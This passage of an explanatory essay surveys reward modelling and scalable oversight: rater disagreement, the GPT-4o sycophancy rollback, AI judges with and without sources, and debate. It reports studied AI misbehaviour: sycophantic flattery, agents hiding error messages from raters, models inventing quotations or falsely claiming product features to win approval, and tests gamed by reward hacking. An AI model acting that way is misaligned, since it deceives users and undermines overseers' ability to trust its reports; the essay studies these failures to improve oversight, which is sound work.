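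This way of adding up votes is called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard reward model trained on comparisons from people with different preferences implicitly combines those preferences by this rule. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the 18 comparisons gives gentle criticism a score of 1.04 and frank criticism 0.60. The reward model therefore predicts that a rater will prefer the gentle reply to the frank one 61% of the time, although only one of the three raters does. Its full ranking (gentle, frank, praise, rewrite) doesn't match that of any of the three raters.

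The result also depends on the weaker replies. If the developers had sampled only the frank and gentle replies, the frank one would have won by two votes to one. The gentle reply wins because Ana and Ben also prefer it to praise and to the rewrite, while Chloe ranks the frank reply last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead propose predicting a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range can signal disagreement. Another approach trains on the share of raters who preferred each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that this only shrinks the gap between the two scores. A two-to-one split becomes a gap of log 2, or about 0.69, which three people with the same mild preference would also produce. Mixing opposite preferences can also lead reward models to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting, as happened in early experiments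 for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

Most preference datasets don't show when raters disagree, because only one person labels each comparison, as was the case for most of InstructGPT's comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, using nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. For most prompts, the replies differed along one of two scales from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, or economic and physical security versus self-expression.

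People in every country varied widely on both scales. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their replies were secular and favoured self-expression, which matched only 41% of the human preferences. Developers usually show raters at most four replies, sampled from such models. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four contained no traditional reply, or none that emphasised security, so a rater who wanted one could not express that preference.

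Zhang and colleagues tested whether this matters for training, using an AI judge to stand in for raters with a particular set of values. When the judge was given ordinary samples, none of the four training methods moved models towards those values, even when the samples came from 21 models. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four replies that represented diverse values, the retrained models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The models could already produce the replies that were missing from the ordinary samples, so the original failure came from which replies the judge was shown.

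Asking people for their reasons reveals some of what their choices alone leave out. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to write and rate criteria for answers to contested questions. The criteria often conflicted. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another called for relevant Islamic context.

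The researchers turned the criteria into scores and tested them on new answers. The scores predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, but matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time.

A developer can also write the standard first and then check it against the public's judgments. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the same group of people and a model applying the company's written rules for its assistants both ranked answers. They agreed about 80% of the time, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories. But the model had been trained on human preference data, so how it applied the rules was not independent of earlier raters.

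### Separating values from mistakes

Collecting more choices would not settle what a rater values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which is what the person values, and a planner p, which covers how the person turns values into actions, including every bias and blind spot. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

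p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner yields exactly that behaviour.

Take a rater who always picks the longer answer. At least four explanations fit:

| What the rater values | How the rater chooses |
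|---|---|
| Length | Always picks the better answer |
| Brevity | Always picks the worse answer |
| Nothing | Picks the longer answer out of habit |
| Accuracy | Mistakes length for a sign of accuracy |

Every explanation predicts the same labels, but they call for very different reward models.

Occam's razor, the principle scientists often use to choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. The explanations based on length, brevity and habit are all about as short as possible, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. Most people would probably find the explanation based on accuracy the most plausible, but the researchers argue, without proving it, that this explanation is longer because it has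 to specify what accuracy is and how the rater misjudges it.

They do prove that simplicity, measured in a reasonable programming language, isn't enough to distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite. If someone pursues R with planner p, someone who values −R and systematically chooses what is worst according to −R behaves identically. The second description is only a couple of minus signs longer.

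Different combinations of values and beliefs can also explain the same choice. In the paper's example, Alice calls a bet at poker with a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She may want money and think Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as evidence that he has them. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might be able to tell which explanation is right, but only if they already knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

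People often agree when they guess each other's values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set would be enough to infer the rest from data. A language model presumably learns many such assumptions from human writing, which may be part of why reward models work as well as they do.

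The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters usually pick the answer they value more and that their mistakes are random, with more mistakes when two answers are close in value. This rules out a rater who always picks the worse answer and one who mistakes length for accuracy, because their errors are systematic. A reward model fitted to the second rater's labels would learn to reward length.

### What raters compare

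Even a rater who makes no mistakes may be judging something other than what the training algorithm assumes. When people compare clips of a robot or a game, the usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable effects,

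regret = V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that point on.

One of the paper's examples is a car near a brick wall. Suppose the harm of a crash is 100 and the harm of a scrape is 5 (both numbers are invented).

| Clip | V(start) | Rewards during the clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the wall until a crash is certain | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
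| Escapes a likely crash with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Most people would prefer the clip with the scrape, which has no regret. The other clip has a higher summed reward because the crash hasn't happened yet. To fit the raters' choice, an algorithm that assumes they add up rewards would have to give the scrape a higher reward than driving without one, which could teach the car to scrape walls.

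Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, an algorithm that assumes they do can recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, given unlimited comparisons. They also prove that the summed-reward assumption lacks this guarantee in several settings, such as when each clip shows a single step. In a simple grid-based driving task, regret predicted real people's choices better than summed reward did, and the policies trained on the resulting reward functions also matched people's interests better. A weakness of the regret assumption is that it requires people to recognise good decisions.

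The difference mostly disappears for chat assistants, because the two assumptions give identical predictions when both clips start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance. Two finished answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, but clips of an AI agent's unfinished work generally don't.

### Errors that point the same way

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, asks how many labels it takes to learn the right policy when feedback is systematically biased on some prompts. A share α of prompts is affected. On these, the chance that a label favours the better answer is ½ + ε in one possible world and ½ − ε in another, and the learner has to work out which world it is in. On all other prompts, the labels are coin tosses. If γ is the cost of guessing wrong, then after n labels the worst-case expected loss is at least

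(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε), or roughly 8ε²

The number of labels needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/(αε²). Halving the share of affected prompts doubles it, and halving ε quadruples it.

Suppose that 1% of prompts are affected, that ε is 0.1, and that developers want to reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ. If they label prompts at random, they need at least about 4,000 labels, nearly all of them on uninformative prompts. If they know which prompts are affected, a majority vote over about 230 labels is enough, though they may have to sort through 23,000 prompts to find 230 affected ones.

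The theorem works only if the two worlds produce different labels. For example, in one world frank criticism is better for users, and raters recognise this 60% of the time. In the other, gentle criticism is better, but raters wrongly favour frank criticism 60% of the time. Frank criticism wins 60% of the comparisons either way, so developers couldn't tell the worlds apart however many labels they collected. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of opposite values again. Gaikwad's proposed simulation seems to run into it, because it reverses the true reward and the raters' bias together. Developers thus need to know which way raters err as well as where, and they have to learn this from something other than the labels.

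### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them.

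The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25 and began reversing it three days later. The company initially judged that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the shift worse. It did not measure how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't show that user ratings alone caused the behaviour.

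OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and released the update. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because thumbs ratings were among its measures. If people give a thumbs-up to agreement, a model that agrees more will do well both in training and in the test.

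The ratings fit two explanations. Users might value agreement, in which case the update served them well, or they might value good advice and sometimes mistake agreement for it. OpenAI chose the second explanation, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It relied on its written rules, which already discouraged sycophancy, and on its staff's own judgments of the model's replies. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that reproduces part of the company's first statement, quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That diagnosis also depends on a view about what users want over time, which a rating of one reply doesn't record.

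### What developers have to assume

Better data can test some assumptions about raters. Showing people the same pair twice reveals whether they have a stable preference, and collecting several labels per pair reveals how much they differ. Other assumptions have to come from the developers, or from whatever the reward model learned about people in pretraining:

- what raters are judging when they choose, such as the result, the quality of a decision or how a reply made them feel
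- where raters make systematic mistakes, and in which direction
- whose standard counts, and for how much, when raters want different things
- whether people would still endorse their choices later

A standard reward model treats every choice as a judgement on a single scale of quality, treats all mistakes as random, gives every label equal weight and takes the first reaction as final. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mostly affects a minority group, labels from members of that group should perhaps count for more. To improve on any of these assumptions, an evaluator would need a model of the people who supply the labels, in addition to any model of the value target.

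## What must an evaluator be able to see and predict?

An evaluator can have the right values and still reward the wrong answer because it lacks a fact. A fair-minded teacher who marks an essay on a book they haven't read will approve some false claims about it. How much this ignorance matters depends partly on where the evaluator gets its information. Ashby sorted regulators into two kinds by the source of their information.

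### Sensing the error or its cause

Ashby called a regulator error-controlled if it senses only the result it is supposed to control, as a thermostat senses the temperature of the room. A cause-controlled regulator senses the disturbance. For example, a heating system with an outdoor thermometer can turn up the furnace when a cold front arrives, before the room cools.

Ashby argued that error-controlled regulation can never be perfect, because the regulator blocks the information it needs. A thermostat detects a cold front only through the change in room temperature that it is supposed to prevent. *Cybernetics Regulation In Biological Systems Selection 7* (2019), a blog post, reproduces his example of a buyer who tests two water baths against similar disturbances for a day. The better bath is the one whose temperature record contains no information about the heat and cold that reached it.

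The integrator described earlier has this limit. When the disturbance jumps from 5 to 8, the output jumps from 20 to 23, and the integrator can only correct the error step by step. A controller that measured the disturbance could switch its action from 15 to 12 at once, keeping the output at 20. But it would have to be designed with the exact effect of the disturbance on the output. If it were designed as though each unit of disturbance added only 0.9 to the output, it would set its action to 12.8 and hold the output at 20.8 indefinitely, because it doesn't measure the output. Conant and Ashby claimed only that cause-controlled regulation can be perfect in principle.

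Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho classify an AI judge that sees only an answer as error-controlled. That overrates the judge, because the error in an answer is often a mismatch with a document the judge hasn't seen, whereas a thermostat's thermometer measures the error in the temperature. In their example about the cost of adding a second floor, the judge read the answer alone three times and found nothing wrong. When they added the retrieved passages, the same judge noticed the price range that the answer had missed.

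### The same judge with and without the source

The Hosho experiments, published in October 2026, kept the judge and its instructions the same and varied what else it saw. An "informed" judge received the material that the output had to respect, such as a source document, and a "blind" judge did not. In one test, three judges from Google and Anthropic assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Each judge's score was the average of the share of unsupported claims it caught and the share of supported claims it passed, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% when blind and between 77.5% and 79.5% when informed. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it scored far lower than the cheapest did with it.

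Other material that looked helpful could make a judge worse. On a set of news summaries, the researchers gave the judge a correct summary written by a person.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5% |
| A correct summary | 55.2% |
| The article | 76.9% |
| The article and a correct summary | 61.8% |

Two good summaries of an article can include different facts. The judge apparently treated a fact as unsupported if the correct summary left it out, even when the fact was in the article. When it had both the article and the correct summary, it wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences, compared with 31% when it had only the article. But on questions with a single right answer, a correct answer helped the judge more than the source did.

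When the judge saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full source, though it made slightly more false complaints. This fits the idea of an adequate partition, which keeps only the distinctions that change a verdict.

### Acting on the judge's reports

A judge's mistakes do more damage when a system acts on them. To measure this, Kumar and colleagues used IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Two small language models wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in all. A judge listed the defects in each response, the model that wrote the response revised it, and a program counted how many requirements the new version met.

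For comparison, the researchers also told the models to revise with no report, and to revise with a perfect list of defects from the checking program. They repeated the experiment on HaluEval QA, a set of factual questions, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Feedback before one round of revision | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval QA answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
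| No revision yet | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| "Revise" only | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 when they followed the blind judge's reports. When they revised without a report, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The blind judge's reports therefore gave no extra help with real failures and led the models to break requirements they had already met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the other 146 were side effects of edits to something else.

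The damage grew with each round of using the blind judge. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after the first round, then to 70.6% and 68.3% after the second and third. With the informed judge, the share rose by 4.8 points, then 2.5, then 0.2.

The blind judge in these IFEval runs saw only the response, an unusually severe handicap. A judge in a real product would normally see the user's request but might not see extra rules the operator had given the model. To imitate this, the researchers showed the judge each request with the checkable requirements removed. One round of revision using this judge's report still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, while revising the same responses without a report raised it by 5.9 points.

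Results on the other datasets were mixed. On HaluEval QA, the blind judge did about as much harm as the bare instruction to revise. On GSM8K, the blind judge's effect could have been due to chance, and the bare instruction did the most harm, spoiling 69 of 265 correct solutions. Even the informed judge spoiled 29 solutions and fixed only 23. It had access to the problem but couldn't reliably identify the wrong solutions. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the informed version improved the results on all three datasets, and the blind version again lowered them. An evaluator therefore needs both access to the relevant facts and the skill to use them.

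Ashby's theory predicted the numbers poorly. Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote down 83 predictions. They tested 81, of which 32 met the thresholds they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. Every attempt to forecast results on individual items from a measure of information failed or found no effect. The number of bits in a report did not determine how much it helped. Its usefulness seemed to depend on whether its complaints were correct, a pattern the researchers noticed only after an earlier prediction had failed. They advise readers to rely on the measurements and treat the theory as a guide to where to look.

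These loops also revise individual answers without changing a model's parameters. They make it plausible that a blind reward model would do similar harm in training, but they don't measure that harm.

### Raters who see part of what happened

People who rate AI agents also often see only part of what the agent does. An agent may browse websites, run commands and edit files while the rater gets only a log or a final message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a rater who has the right values but must guess what happened from incomplete observations.

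In one of their examples, an agent has to install software and can add an option to the command that hides error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, and skipping the installation is worth 0. A failure is worth −4 if the log shows the error and −6 if it doesn't, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing.

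The log shows the same message after every success. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the job or that it hid a failure. If the rater thinks these equally likely, they will value an empty log at −3, the average of 0 for skipping the job and −6 for hiding a failure.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |
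| Installs and shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 3.5 |

Training on this rater's comparisons teaches the agent to hide errors, and would do so as long as the rater thought an empty log had less than a two-thirds chance of concealing a failure. This happens even though the rater's values are correct, and more labels from the same rater would not change it.

A more suspicious rater would remove this incentive but could create another. Suppose a different program prints nothing when it installs correctly, and success is again worth 10. If the rater thinks silence is equally likely to mean the agent succeeded or did nothing, a silent success looks worth only 5. The agent can switch on a detailed log that proves it did the work. If the clutter makes the result worth 1 less to the user, the noisy success is worth 9 and looks worth 9, so training favours it over the better,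 silent one.

Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than a reference policy and the rater overestimates it by more. In overjustification, a policy is worse than the reference policy but the rater underestimates it by less. Neither fault requires the agent to intend anything.

They prove that these are the only two ways for such training to go wrong, provided that the same events always produce the same observations and the comparisons are unlimited. The argument starts from an identity:

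apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose no policy both looks best to the rater and is truly best. Compared with the truly best policy, the one that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. That difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so the policy that looks best must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate or both. A larger overestimate makes it a case of deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimate makes it one of overjustification.

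A rater who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not have this problem. They would know that the agent always tries to install and always hides errors, so they would treat every empty log as a failure and value the strategy at its true average of 2. Raters rarely know that much, but they might get closer if developers told them what tricks earlier versions of an agent had learned.

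### Policies that learn to convince raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary feedback training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a hard coding problem.

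For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model built from judgements of such arguments, and another against one built from users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they imitated a hurried human tester by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. For 250 problems, each group judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

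| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training, but people approved more of them. On the reading task with the task-specific reward model, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The programmers did worse even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

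Training changed the kind of mistakes the models made. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it invented more convincing quotations, including one full of economic statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first one.

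Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of standard training, but a later replication casts doubt on that. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task was ever given the passage. The policy was given only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to identify a correct answer. In the replication, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

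Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passage for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly, but other parts of the original setup seem to have contributed to the reward hacking. They repeated one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the study with human raters, so we don't know how convincing the wrong answers would have been after these changes.

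*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They defend withholding the passage as a way to simulate raters who have no time to check a long document, and point out that many developers also cut long texts. But their human raters did have the passage, though only for three minutes, so the reward models had less information than those raters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about well-run feedback training. It is better evidence about evaluators that can't see the source, since a reward model that can't check an argument can still reward it for sounding convincing.

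### Modelling what the rater believed

One remedy is to interpret each label according to what the rater thought had happened. In the earlier example, a robot hand seemed to grasp an object but was only hovering in front of it. If developers know that the rater believed the hand had grasped the object, they can treat the approval as approval of grasping, not hovering.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that people judge behaviour by features, such as whether a hand grasped a ball, and that each feature has a weight expressing how much the person likes it:

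true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its weight)

rating = sum of (strength the rater believes each feature has × its weight)

Suppose a rater gives one clip 5 points, believing the hand grasped the ball, and a second clip 3 points, believing the hand grasped the ball but also hit the table. The weights must be 5 for grasping and −2 for hitting the table. If the hand in the first clip was really hovering, that clip's true value is 0. An ordinary reward model would learn to give that clip 5 points.

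For this to work, developers have to know three things:

- which features the rater cares about
- how strongly each feature is really present in anything the system might do
- how strongly the rater will believe each feature is present after any given observation

The feedback then has to supply only the weights, but it may not determine them. If the rater believed that every grasp came with a blow to the table, we could infer from the ratings only that the two weights add up to 3, so they could be 5 and −2 or 10 and −7. The ambiguity goes away if the rater's beliefs vary enough between observations to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

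Lang and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this idea on their installation examples, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four test cases where ordinary training chose the wrong policy, training that accounted for those beliefs chose the right one three times, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, the labels left too much ambiguity. They also proved that without such ambiguity, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

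Knowing which features are really present may be the hardest of the three requirements. If the system writes a mathematical proof that the rater can't follow, somebody or something else has to know whether the proof is correct. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can fully list a person's features and beliefs. They prove that a substitute model is good enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, as long as the ratings still determine the values. They propose, but did not test, building one from the internal features of a large pretrained model, which might already represent both what happened and what a person would believe.

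### Judging after the consequences

Another remedy, proposed in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is to collect the rating after the rater has seen what happened next. Someone who rates shopping advice at the end of a chat has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well, and the chatbot's own claims influence that prediction. Waiting for real consequences is slow and can be harmful, so Liang, Hu and colleagues use a language model to simulate them.

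In their main experiment, a chatbot advised a simulated customer who needed, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored each outcome by its true utility, which was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who paid $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $800 would score 0.8.

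When a language model playing the customer gave feedback right after the chat, training the chatbot on that feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility to below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. When the feedback was based on simulated outcomes, both measures rose, and the chatbot told the customer when no product was suitable.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

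| Feedback used in training | Rating before | Rating after | True utility | Share who regretted their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the chat | 3.74 out of 5 | 2.65 out of 5 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcomes | 3.69 out of 5 | 3.71 out of 5 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's ratings straight after the chat were almost the same for the two chatbots, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Training on simulated outcomes also modestly improved results on separate tests of truthfulness, sycophancy and privacy, although all the training data came from shopping conversations.

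Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation helps even when it is inaccurate. The simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot can't increase its reward by making the simulator's predictions too optimistic. Errors in the simulator can still misdirect training, but the chatbot can't make them larger by flattering or lying to the customer.

The shopping task was a favourable test because true utility mainly measured whether a purchase met the requirement, which the raters also learned in hindsight. Advice about a career or a medical treatment has consequences that unfold over years and depend on many later choices, and the researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture them. The rater still judges the outcome, so the simulator doesn't need a model of what people value, but it has to predict the consequences that people would care about. If it reports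 a television's resolution but not that the manufacturer sells its customers' viewing records, raters will approve of purchases that they would later regret.

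## Can a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system?

In the shopping experiment, a simulator predicted what would happen, and the rater only had to say whether the result was good. Researchers hope to extend this division of labour to supervising AI systems that are better than people at the work being judged. They call this problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that might outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

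In terms of Lang and Forré's calculation, a stronger AI could report which features an output has, and a person who can't follow a proof or read a large program would only have to supply the weights for how much each feature matters. Recursive reward modelling and debate both aim at roughly this. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels that are partly wrong, and developers hope it will pick up what the labels were meant to convey.

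### Assistants that help judge their successors

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed recursive reward modelling, which builds up an overseer's abilities in stages:

1. People train a first assistant on tasks they can judge without help.
2. The assistant helps them evaluate outputs on a harder task, and their judgements train a reward model.
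3. That reward model trains a more capable assistant.
4. The new assistant helps with evaluation on a still harder task, and the cycle repeats.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) points out that only the first assistant learns from unaided human feedback, and each later stage relies on the one before.

For example, a town council might want an AI to redesign its bus network. The councillors can't check a 500-page plan, but they could train one assistant to estimate travel times and another to audit costs. The assistants might report that the plan shortens the average commute by four minutes and leaves two villages without an evening bus. The councillors would still have to decide whether that is a good trade. The assistants would mention the villages only if the councillors thought to ask about them, or if an assistant had learned that the councillors care about such things.

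Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They note that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding it, but they expect it to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation. They leave aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them. They think the method works with any answer to those questions if people supply enough feedback.

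Mistakes can pass from one stage to the next. If each of five stages had a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody noticed, the chance of reaching the end without one would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Later assistants might catch earlier flaws, or they might have learned to overlook them.

The experiments so far mostly test a single stage. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model answered hard questions better than either the model or the people alone. Two later experiments with people, in *Confirmation bias* (2025), found no overall advantage for the kinds of assistance they tested. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. In that work, larger models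 wrote answers that were harder to fault, but they were also better critics.

### Two AIs and a judge

An assistant may not point out its own mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes rewarding a second AI for pointing them out. The two AIs play a zero-sum game in which each answers a question and then they take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.

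Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate can work even though the judge hadn't thought of either fact, but only if the judge can say which of two possible holidays is better.

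Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A counting problem shows why that might be true. Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to 78,500, at least one is false, and Bob points to it. Alice has to divide that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to check whether it is prime.

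If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little the judge has to read. If one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation with s simple steps, and the other, Bob, names the step he disputes, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For about a million steps, that is 20 bits to find the disputed step and 3 to read its output and two inputs.

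These proofs assume that the question has a right answer and that the judge can recognise a correct final step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), another theoretical paper, explicitly treats human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the procedure can use without explaining how they are produced. In its example, a debate about a large change to a program narrows down to which version of a library the company is running, a fact the judge can look up. The holiday debate could narrow down to whether the judge likes beaches more than glaciers, which only the judge can say.

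A debate can also fail because nobody can find the flaw in an argument. In early trials, dishonest debaters could break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that an honest opponent knew one of them was false but couldn't tell which. In the 2025 paper's remedy, Bob gives each subclaim a probability, and Alice has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't reliably show that Bob's doubts are misplaced, so on average she loses.

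The remedy also rejects some correct arguments. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent subclaims all being true, its probability is 90% when each subclaim has a probability of 99.9%, but 37% when each has a probability of 99%. Few people could tell 99% confidence from 99.9%. The paper's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only if she can find a stable argument, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities hardly affect the conclusion. The paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem was wrong, until a correction in July 2026.

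### What the debate trials found

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges to answer questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Two debaters who had the full text each argued for a different answer. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement researchers call consultancy.

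| Help for the judge | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 92.5% | about 89% |

The human figure in the last row comes from an earlier study of similar questions. Debate made people almost as accurate as those who had read the story. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

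Software checked every quotation and showed the judge which ones appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues warn that, without this tool, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. So the judges had one reliable source of facts that neither debater controlled.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the adviser is wrong half the time. On the three tasks with a hidden text, debate also beat answering alone, except with the weakest judge, but giving the judge the text worked even better. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone.

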